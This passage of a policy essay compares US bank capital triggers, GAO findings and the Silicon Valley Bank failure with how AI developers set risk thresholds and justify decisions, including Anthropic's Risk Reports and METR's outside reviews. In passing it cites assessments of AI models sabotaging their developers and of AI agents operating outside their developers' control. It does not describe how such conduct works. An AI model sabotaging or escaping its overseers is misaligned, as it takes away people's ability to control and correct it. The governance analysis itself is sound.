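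| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity at or below 2% of total assets, whatever the other ratios | | | Closure within 90 days, with a narrow exception |

A bank that fails any one capital test is undercapitalised. For example, a fast-growing bank with 9% total capital and 6% Tier 1 capital passes two of the three tests but fails the third if its leverage ratio is 3.5%. In 2015 regulators raised the Tier 1 thresholds and added another ratio, but they left the 2% threshold unchanged.

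Regulators can require a significantly undercapitalised bank to sell new shares, merge with another bank, shrink or dismiss directors, among other measures. The regulator chooses among them, but the law presumes that it will require a share sale or a merger, restrict dealings with affiliated companies and cap the interest paid on deposits. To skip one of these three presumed measures, the regulator has to determine that it would not help.

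Within 90 days of a bank becoming critically undercapitalised, the regulator must hand it to a receiver, who winds it up, or a conservator, who runs it. The regulator may do something else only if it documents why that would work better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, agrees. That permission lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator makes a new determination. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised on average in the quarter that begins 270 days after it crossed the line, the regulator must appoint a receiver unless the bank meets four conditions, including positive net worth and a falling share of bad loans, and the heads of the regulator and the FDIC both certify that they do not expect it to fail.

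Congress let regulators set most of the numbers but required the critical line to fall between 2% of total assets and 65% of the minimum leverage ratio. That ratio was 4%, so the upper limit was 2.6%. The regulators chose 2%, the most lenient figure allowed.

Regulators kept a good deal of discretion above these minimums. After notice and a chance for a hearing, a regulator can treat a bank in an unsafe or unsound condition much as if it were one category lower. The law gives no matching power to move a bank up, so judgment can only raise the minimum. A downgrade cannot start the 90-day clock, which depends on capital alone, but regulators can close a bank under other laws.

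The 1991 act also required regulators to set standards beyond capital, including numerical ones for earnings and loan quality. In 1994, before this requirement had much effect, Congress gave regulators wide flexibility in how to use those standards. GAO later concluded that the amended section left regulators with about as much discretion as they had before 1991. Congress thus kept a firm trigger for capital, the measure that was easiest to agree on, but again left regulators to judge the earlier warning signs.

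### The failures of 2008 to 2010

The law faced no serious test for 15 years, and no bank failed between June 2004 and January 2007. The financial crisis that followed brought more than 300 failures by 2011, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of almost $60 billion. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) tracked every bank that fell below one of the three lowest capital thresholds between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these 569 banks, 270 failed, 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks at the end of the period, 46 had dissolved with little or no loss to the fund, and only 30 were open and in reasonable health.

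All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money, although the law's purpose was to prevent or minimise such losses. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for another 25 banks that failed without triggering the law. After allowing for differences in the banks' condition, GAO found that going through the process reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

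The law was meant to make regulators act early, but it mostly applied to banks that it was too late to save. This does not show that the law was useless, because GAO had no comparison group of banks operating without it. The law may have prevented some failures by giving every bank a reason to stay well above the lines, and FDIC officials told GAO that banks often held extra capital for that purpose. Regulators also found that the 90-day deadline backed state officials who came under pressure to keep a bank open, and gave possible buyers time to inspect it, which raised their bids.

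Capital is a lagging measure. When a borrower stops paying, the loan becomes overdue, but the bank's earnings, and then its capital, fall only when it sets money aside for the expected loss. A bank in trouble has a strong incentive to delay this. At the end of 2007, bad loans made up 3.18% of assets at banks that later failed, mostly in 2009 and 2010, and 1% at similar healthy banks.

Supervisors using their judgment noticed the trouble much earlier. They kept watch lists and rated each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its overall condition and on six components, including capital, loan quality and management. The ratings are called CAMELS, after the components' initials. The figures below cover somewhat different groups of failed banks.

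| Event | Time before failure |
|---|---|
| Bank goes on a watch list | Median of 631 days |
| Overall rating falls to 3 | Median of 508 days |
| Bank falls below the first capital line | Two quarters or less in nearly half of cases |
| First enforcement action, failures from January 2008 to June 2009 | 180 days or less in half of cases |

Supervisors knew of the banks' problems but often did little until shortly before failure. In 28% of the failures in the last row, they took no enforcement action until the final 90 days. They acted sooner as the crisis went on, and that share fell to about 8% after June 2009. The Federal Reserve rejected GAO's description of its enforcement as inconsistent. It also attributed the results partly to the period studied, when weak banks could not find new investors.

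Many banks on watch lists survive, so the lists predict failure less well than they seem to in hindsight. The stricter problem list held 860 banks in September 2010, and 157 banks failed that year. Harsh action against every listed bank would have hurt many that were going to recover.

GAO wanted the law to include earlier triggers. It tested several measures that researchers had found useful in the 1990s, and they predicted failure one to two years ahead. A large rise in bad loans (one standard deviation) increased a bank's chance of failing within a year from about 2.8% to 7.8%. Based on all the measures together, the 25 banks that never triggered the law had an average 20% chance of failing, compared with 3% for healthy banks. In GAO's survey of specialists, 26 of 28 thought that a trigger based on loan quality would improve the law.

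The FDIC agreed to consider changes but warned that such triggers carried a greater risk of unintended consequences. The warning had some basis, since regulators had tried in the 1990s to measure how concentrated a bank's loans were and had not found a reliable way. Later in 2011, the Federal Reserve OIG (2011) and its counterparts at the other regulators reached a diagnosis similar to GAO's. They found that regulators had applied the law appropriately, but that its reliance on capital limited what it could do. The mandatory triggers still depend on capital, although *Fixing prompt corrective action* (Kupiec 2016) recommended the ratio of a bank's bad assets to its capital and reserves, which depositors could also check for themselves.

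### The same bank under two examiners

The delays could have been reasonable caution. Having two supervisors examine the same bank would help show whether their judgment is consistent, and American law provides for something close to this. Many state-chartered banks in good condition alternate between federal and state examiners every 12 or 18 months. The turns follow a calendar, so federal examiners are not especially likely to arrive when a bank is doing badly.

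*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013), a working paper published the next year in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, compared the ratings that these federal and state examiners gave on the same scale between 1996 and 2010. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades, while state examiners made slightly more than half of the upgrades, so a bank's rating tended to worsen in years with a federal exam and partly recover in years with a state one. The gap was widest for the quality of management, where examiners have the most room for judgment.

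States whose examiners were more lenient than federal ones had more bank failures, and banks that the two sides rated further apart were more likely to get into severe trouble later, which suggests that the tougher ratings were also more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues traced the leniency mainly to concern for the local economy, since state examiners were softer where unemployment was high, and partly to a shortage of staff and money. They found no evidence that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. One of the four researchers worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and the Federal Reserve was one of the regulators being compared, though the method left little room for favouring it.

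Under federal examiners, the same banks also reported more bad loans, lower profits and higher capital ratios. Their borrowers had presumably not become worse within a year, so the banks seem to have been admitting losses they had been slow to record. Even when a minimum capital ratio is a bright line, the ratio a bank reports depends partly on how closely someone has examined its loans.

### Silicon Valley Bank

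Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023 without coming near any of the capital thresholds that trigger mandatory action. At the end of 2022 its total capital was about 16% of risk-weighted assets, well above the 10% needed to count as well capitalised. It had put a large part of its customers' deposits into long-term government and mortgage bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Accounting rules let it ignore losses on bonds it intended to hold to maturity. Those losses came to about $15 billion, nearly as much as its parent company's equity of about $16 billion. When the bank sold other bonds at a loss and announced that it needed new capital, customers withdrew $42 billion in a day.

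Supervisors had noticed much of this. By the time the bank failed, they had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. In late 2021 they criticised its preparations for a run, and in 2022 they lowered their rating of its management. They then spent more than seven months drafting an informal agreement requiring it to fix some of its weaknesses, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

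In the review it published seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) accepted much of the blame. It found that supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had not done enough about those they did identify. Zahn (2023), in *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*, quoted Michael Barr, who led the review, as writing that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". Barr also blamed a change in supervisory policy that had lowered standards, a conclusion that bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, found interesting but nebulous. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley* argued that inflation and the Fed's own interest rate rises mattered more than the 2018 relaxation of the rules for midsize banks, which the Fed had blamed. Those explanations are compatible,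 because rising rates caused the losses and supervision was supposed to make the bank prepare for them.

Both the mandatory trigger and supervisory discretion failed at SVB. Several of GAO's earlier triggers probably would have missed the problem too. Drafters had learned from banks that made bad loans, but SVB had very few, so neither a loan-quality trigger nor Kupiec's ratio would have signalled trouble. GAO measured a bank's ability to meet withdrawals by its holdings of securities. SVB's came to about 60% of its liabilities, more than twice the usual share at healthy banks, so it looked exceptionally safe by that measure, even though those securities ruined it. A trigger that counted bonds at their market price would have worked, and supervisors who understood the bank already had the figures.

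### Supervision since 2023

Barr's covering letter to the review listed changes that the Fed needed to make, or had already begun, in its rules and supervision, according to Arnold & Porter's *Federal Reserve, California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation Reports on Failure* (2023). That summer, regulators proposed that large banks count more of their bond losses when calculating capital. GAO, which first suggested tripwires in 1991, again asked Congress in 2024 to consider requiring triggers based on something other than capital.

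Policy changed direction in October 2025, when the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed limiting formal criticisms mainly to practices likely to cause material financial harm. The next month, the Fed told its supervisors to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less effort on procedures and paperwork. This focus might have helped with SVB if examiners had spent the time on its bonds. It could also make them slower to raise concerns they cannot yet quantify. Supervisors received two rather different messages about how to use their judgment within three years, while the 2% line has stayed the same since 1992.

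### Lessons for AI thresholds

**Triggers built on lagging measures act late.** In AI, the clearest evidence of danger is often the slowest to arrive. A completed trial with novices, a confirmed doubling of research speed and an actual attack are more like a fall in a bank's capital, which shows up late, than a rise in overdue loans, which shows up earlier. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's research threshold can rest on what the company expects. Earlier signals include a large order for computing power, a steep rise in test scores from one model to the next, and alarms raised by a company's own staff.

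Earlier signals are also wrong more often. The United States had about 8,300 banks in early 2008. If 300 of them were going to fail, a trigger that caught 80% of those and wrongly caught 5% of the rest would flag 240 failing banks and 400 healthy ones. Closing all 640 would be absurd, but examining them or stopping their dividends for a few months might be well worth it. The equivalent for AI is a low threshold that only starts a review. SVB's failure is also a reason to use several different signals, since the old ones may not detect the next danger.

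**A mandatory minimum limits delay.** The 90-day rule is useful for AI because of what it requires of a regulator that wants more time. The regulator must write down its reasons, get another agency to agree, and repeat both steps three months later. An AI law could set a similar deadline, starting when a developer first says it cannot rule out having crossed a threshold. After the deadline, the strict safeguards would apply unless an outside body agreed they were unnecessary.

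Such a deadline would hardly have sped up OpenAI's finding on Astra or Anthropic's on its research threshold, since both came within about three months. It would matter for a company that left the question open for a year. It would also have to run from an event the company could not postpone, such as a test result or a regulator's notice.

A bank regulator that wants more time needs approval from the FDIC, whose insurance fund pays if the delay goes wrong. AI companies don't have to get approval from anyone who would bear the consequences of their mistakes.

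**Early action requires judgment, but supervisors also need an obligation to act on it.** Supervisors put failing banks on watch lists nearly two years before they failed, when no capital threshold could have helped, but they were not obliged to act. A rule can create that obligation without defining what counts as a danger, by attaching a consequence to the supervisor's own concern. For example, if a serious finding stayed unresolved for six months, the bank might automatically have to stop growing. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out serious alerts works in much the same way.

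People may stop recording concerns if each one triggers an unpleasant consequence. Anthropic gave a similar reason for separating its risk assessments from any duty to pause. It would help to keep the first automatic step small and to have outsiders check the records for concerns that nobody wrote up.

### Audited accounts, many failures and a public supervisor

Banks are a favourable case for fixed lines because they file standard accounts every quarter and examiners visit to check them. Even so, the figures varied depending on the examiner. AI has no agreed way to measure dangerous abilities, and test scores are easier to influence than accounts. If capital ratios need a sceptical examiner to check them, test scores need one even more.

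Bank regulators can also learn from hundreds of past failures. GAO was able to estimate how much a rise in bad loans adds to the chance of failure because it had 295 failures and thousands of surviving banks to compare. The law also requires an inspector general to write a review of any failure that causes a large loss, now generally above $50 million. AI has had a growing number of incidents but no catastrophes of the kind that AI thresholds describe, so nobody can calculate how far a given test score raises the chance of one. AI thresholds modeled on the banking lines would therefore lack the kind of evidence that supports those lines.

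The largest difference between bank supervision and self-assessment by AI developers is who has the discretion. A bank supervisor who waits may be protecting local jobs, avoiding a quarrel or hoping for better news, but the supervisor's agency does not receive the bank's profits. GAO, inspectors general and Congress can also demand the agency's files. A developer that decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold earns the revenue if it decides the model has not, and it controls most of the files. The equivalent at SVB would have been to let the bank's own directors rate its management and decide when the 90 days began.

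Under international rules that took effect in Europe around 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default, and the estimates determined how much capital they had to hold. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German banks that did so. Borrowers defaulted more often than the models had predicted, and the banks had charged those borrowers higher interest, which suggests that the lenders knew about the extra risk. Supervisors had approved the models beforehand, so approval by a public body did not by itself remove the bias.

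Developers know their models far better than any agency does, as SVB's managers knew its bonds. A developer's staff will usually be the first to notice a new danger, which is a good reason to let the company impose restrictions early on its own judgment, but a much weaker reason to let it lift them. American banking law requires a public regulator to decide when restrictions are lifted and, for the weakest banks, requires the FDIC to agree.

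## Duties to give reasons as a check on discretion

An American regulator may keep a critically undercapitalised bank open, but it must explain in writing why that would work better than closing the bank. Legal systems often impose a duty like this where they cannot settle a decision in advance. The decision-maker can still choose either outcome but has to show its reasoning to someone else.

Suppose an agency clears a model in March, explaining that it scored 58 on a biology test and that novices in a trial did no better with its help than with a search engine. The agency needs trial results to give the second reason, and has to admit it if it has none. If it holds back a model with the same results in June, the developer can ask what is different. An outsider with access to the trial data can check whether the agency misread them. If the agency had written only that it had weighed all the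 evidence and considered the risk low, the developer and the outsider would have had little to challenge.

### Courts that send decisions back

American courts can set aside a federal agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Department of Transportation had ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically, which it estimated could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. By 1981 carmakers planned to use automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and owners could unhook most of these belts and leave them unhooked. The department's road safety agency, now under a new administration, concluded that it could not be sure the rule would get more people to wear belts, and that the rule was not worth its cost of about $1 billion. It cancelled the rule, and insurers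 sued.

All nine justices faulted the agency for not discussing whether to require airbags if automatic belts were likely to fail. Five justices also objected to its assumption that people who ignored ordinary belts would unhook automatic ones. An automatic belt protects passengers who are too lazy to do anything, while an ordinary belt protects only those who fasten it, and the agency had not dealt with this difference.

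The Court sent the question back to the agency rather than ordering airbags, so the agency could have cancelled the rule again with better reasons. In 1984 the department instead issued a new rule, which phased in automatic protection starting with 1987 models unless enough states required seat belt use. Too few states passed qualifying laws, and in 1991 Congress required airbags.

Courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time, even if its lawyers later think of better ones. An agency that changes its mind also has to acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, though it need not prove the new policy is better (*FCC v. Fox*, 2009). Anthropic's rewordings of its research threshold in 2026 would probably meet that requirement, since the company announced and explained them. The footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was reckless would not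 meet it, because none of the published lists of changes included the footnote.

This kind of review can make agencies timid. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued that hostile court decisions had pushed the same road safety agency away from writing rules and towards recalling defective cars, which was easier to defend in court but did less for safety. An AI regulator that had to defend every threshold in court might set fewer.

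### Comply or explain

Britain's code of corporate governance, which dates from the Cadbury report of 1992, relies on shareholders instead of judges to assess companies' explanations. A listed company must follow each provision, such as having different people as chair and chief executive, or explain why it does not. No regulator has to approve the explanation. Shareholders who dislike it can sell their shares or vote against the directors.

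Many of the explanations have been poor. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud (2010) followed 245 British companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance with the code rose, but companies that departed from it often gave standard, uninformative explanations. A 2009 study for the European Commission found insufficient explanations in more than 60% of cases where companies departed from their national codes.

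Shareholders have not pressed much for better explanations. Iain MacNeil and Xiao Li (2006) found signs that investors tolerated departures from the British code as long as a company's shares were doing well. This is a serious problem for AI, because a developer's shareholders gain when it releases a model, and most of the people a dangerous model could harm own no shares in it. Flexibility still had some value, since Arcot and Bruno found in separate work that companies with genuine reasons for departing from the code performed better than the others, including those that followed it mechanically.

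### Who reads the reasons for AI decisions

**Anthropic's Risk Reports.** Most developers publish a system card with each new model. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which cover all its released models and its riskiest internal ones together. Each report must set out the threats considered, the evidence on what the models can do, the safeguards, and the risk that remains. It must also explain why the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals already impose similar risks, it must describe how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to press for regulation.

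Each report must also discuss how Anthropic's practice has departed from the previous report, which makes inconsistency easier to see. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity commentary from ai.rud.is, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low" between its first two reports. It also revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering a gap in its filters that had lasted eleven months. A company that published only the latest assessment of its latest model could have closed the gap without disclosing how reliable its earlier assurance had been.

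Anthropic's own experts draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The company may redact the public version to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety, or to comply with the law. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly. At least 200 employees receive the full text. Until July 2026 all staff with ordinary clearance were entitled to it, but most of them now get a lightly redacted version. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly.

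Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, normally by the time they release it. They must write down beforehand how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, including a safety margin. In the report, they must justify the decision to go ahead, describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and say whether outsiders influenced the decision. A developer that finds a risk unacceptable has to reduce it and, if necessary, keep the model off the market. The public usually sees at most a summary of the report. Developers that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act.

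When a large developer releases a frontier model, California's SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators took part. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models internally, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. It may redact what it publishes, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. The law requires the assessments and their results, but not an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

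A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British law has required one for offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, and the regulator must accept it before a platform operates. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the safeguards report required by its *Preparedness Framework*. Staff list the ways a model could cause severe harm, match each to the safeguards against it, and assess how well these work and how much risk remains. OpenAI reviews the report itself instead of submitting it to a regulator.

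| Reasons | Main readers | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Two executives, the board, the oversight trust, at least 200 employees, and the public in redacted form | The executives decide. The trust can ask for an outside review. The board and the trust must approve a report that leans heavily on rivals' risks |
| Model reports under the EU's code | The AI Office | Demand more information, test the model, and have the Commission restrict or withdraw it or fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
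| Disclosures under SB 53 | The public, the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General | The Attorney General can seek penalties for missing or misleading disclosures. Nobody can block a model because its developer reasoned badly |
| OpenAI's safeguards reports | The Safety Advisory Group, company leaders and a committee of the board | The group advises, the leaders decide, and the board can reverse them |

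Williams and Freund noted that Anthropic's Risk Reports contain much the same information as the reports expected in California and the EU. The same document is much more useful in the EU than in California, because EU officials can act when its argument is weak.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since 2025, which provides some evidence of what outside reviewers can do with a company's reasons. The first was a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR (2025) agreed and thought the redactions were justified on balance. METR had read the full text and a draft critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, and had questioned key employees, so it could see internal disagreement as well as the company's final position.

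METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of a similar Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the later one. METR read five passages that the public could not, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions.

Reviewers could also disagree in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim in its first Risk Report that the risk from automated research was very low, partly because the survey evidence was weak. Much as the Supreme Court found in *State Farm*, the conclusion might have been correct, but the reasons did not establish it. METR again updated its review after the report changed. Unlike the road safety agency, Anthropic did not have to suspend anything while it improved its argument.

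The terms of the reviews varied. METR's staff based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) only on the internal version of the August report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. However, readers cannot learn about a review that a company has vetoed, so a record of published, uncensored reviews doesn't show how often companies use their vetoes. METR agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced a new arrangement for independent evaluators, and expects different terms in future.

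Anthropic's policy promises reviewers more freedom in a formal external review. They may publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, and they must say whether the redactions were reasonable and whether they mattered to any disagreement. But the policy requires such a review only if a significantly redacted report covers a model that Anthropic thinks has crossed its research threshold. Since the November finding concerned the company's overall pace and future models, Anthropic could be past the threshold without any single model triggering a review. The oversight trust could close this gap by requesting one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the trust had not done so for the August report and thought it should at least do so for the next one.

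Reviewers were also slow. Anthropic's policy asks for comments within 30 days, but METR published its review of the misalignment section 67 days after the August report appeared, and its review of the research section after 83 days. By then, nearly four months had passed since the date the report covered, and Anthropic had released more capable models. Part of the delay allowed a much deeper investigation. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data, and its understanding of what might slow progress changed several times as it received more detail. A reviewer with 30 days and only the report would probably have settled on an earlier, less accurate view.

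### What the redactions prevented

In that investigation, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what METR published, but METR had the right to reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. Such disclosure lets readers discount conclusions that rest on hidden evidence instead of assuming that the visible evidence is the whole case.

METR used the right and listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It could state its overall conclusions freely. But with most of the best evidence removed, METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal for such an important question. Researchers at both organisations were unsure which of several interpretations of the hidden evidence was right, and readers could not form their own view or compare it with evidence from elsewhere. Some redactions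 were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

The earlier example of a biased company shows how much redactions can weaken outside review. That company cleared a dangerous model about 34% of the time by accepting three favourable readings of the evidence. Suppose an outside reviewer can block the decision and accepts each reading half the time. If the reviewer can examine all three readings, the chance of clearing the model falls to about 4%. If redactions hide one reading, the chance is about 9%, and if they hide two, it is about 17%. If they hide all three, it is 34% again, however good the reviewer is.

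METR saw Anthropic's evidence, but the redactions stopped everyone else from checking METR's reading of it. Although one informed reader is much better than none, the public still has to trust a single organisation, and if METR misread the data, nobody outside the two organisations could find out. Anthropic's worry about helping its rivals go faster is serious, but a second independent reviewer with the same access would have reduced this reliance on METR without Anthropic having to publish anything.

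### Objections

People can write their reasons after they have made up their minds. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 men on board died. Contractors and officials had recently finished a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that they had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after decades in service. They had treated the safety case as paperwork and missed the dangers that probably caused the fire. An AI developer with a launch date could treat its safety case the same way.

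Judges have sometimes caught officials justifying a decision after making it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Secretary of Commerce said he wanted a citizenship question in the 2020 census to help enforce voting rights. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court, by five votes to four, found the stated reason contrived and sent the decision back. It could do so only because it had the emails and memos as well as the official explanation. A reviewer who sees only a finished Risk Report, as Jurkovic and colleagues did, has no comparable way to tell whether the argument came before the decision.

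A duty to give reasons can also produce boilerplate. British companies wrote plenty of it even when they only had to explain why one person held two jobs. Lawyers will also prefer bland wording if a candid sentence could later appear in a lawsuit. Reviewers can test for boilerplate by asking whether the same sentence would be just as true in a rival's report. A claim that safeguards are "robust" would be, but a claim that attackers failed in a stated number of attempts would not. The test works only if somebody can refuse a bad answer. *State Farm* forced a better explanation because the agency would otherwise have lost its case.

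Reviewers may also depend on the companies they review. METR is unpaid, but it needs access that a company can decline to renew. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the companies also supply the computing tokens METR uses for research. Anthropic's policy bars formal reviewers who have financial interests in the company or relatives, partners or housemates who work there, and the trust must approve the choice. These rules deal with personal conflicts better than with the need for access. To its credit, Anthropic gave METR more access in August after METR criticised it in May, but a company that preferred a gentler reviewer could find one.

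METR has also assessed companies without starting from their arguments. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk of AI agents operating outside their developers' control at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR chose the question and built the assessment itself, and it reported that, except where noted, none of the companies had withheld anything important to its conclusions. Outside assessments like this usefully complement a duty to give reasons, because a company that reviews only the topics it chooses can give excellent reasons and still leave out the danger that matters.

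The most damaging objection is that most of these readers cannot change the decision. METR can publish a criticism but cannot delay a release. Williams and Freund doubted that a Risk Report admitting unacceptable risk while defending a release would provoke the kind of public reaction that a pause would. Publicity has some effect, since Anthropic twice revised reports while METR was reviewing them. But a company can revise an argument far more easily than it can hold back a model, so it would be unwise to expect criticism alone to make it hold one back.

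If a court had the power to reverse a decision, its ruling might come too late. The justices decided *State Farm* 20 months after the agency cancelled the rule, and an AI model may be obsolete by then. The reviewer would therefore have to rule before release, or the model would have to stay restricted until the review was finished. Keeping the model restricted would give the developer a reason to provide clear answers quickly, since the developer would bear the delay.

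### Features of an effective duty

Several of the weaknesses above have fairly specific remedies, and some developers or governments already use parts of them.

1. **Say beforehand what would change the conclusion.** A developer might write that it judges a model to be below a weapons threshold, and that it would change its mind if novices in a trial succeeded twice as often with the model's help. Anyone could then hold it to that when the trial ended. The EU's code comes closest, with its demand for the conditions under which a justification would fail. Mowshowitz wanted something similar from Anthropic when he asked what expert score would have altered its view of Mythos 5.2.
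2. **File the reasons before acting, and judge the decision on those alone.** A dated document makes it harder to find a better argument later, and reviewers should be able to see the drafts and any internal dissent. METR had some of this in 2025, when it read the stress-testing team's critique.
3. **Explain every departure from an earlier decision.** This should cover changes in wording as well as in results, with a complete list of changes.
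4. **Let the reviewer see everything, and tell the public what is missing.** Where most of the evidence has to stay secret, at least two reviewers should see it independently.
5. **Take the choice of reviewer and the power of veto away from the developer.** A regulator could appoint reviewers from an approved list and guarantee them access by law, as it does for bank examiners.
6. **Give somebody the power to send the decision back.** The model's restrictions should stay in place until the developer has answered, with a deadline for the reviewer so that silence does not become a ban. The reviewer need not choose the outcome. If the developer's second set of reasons is good enough, it can release the model.
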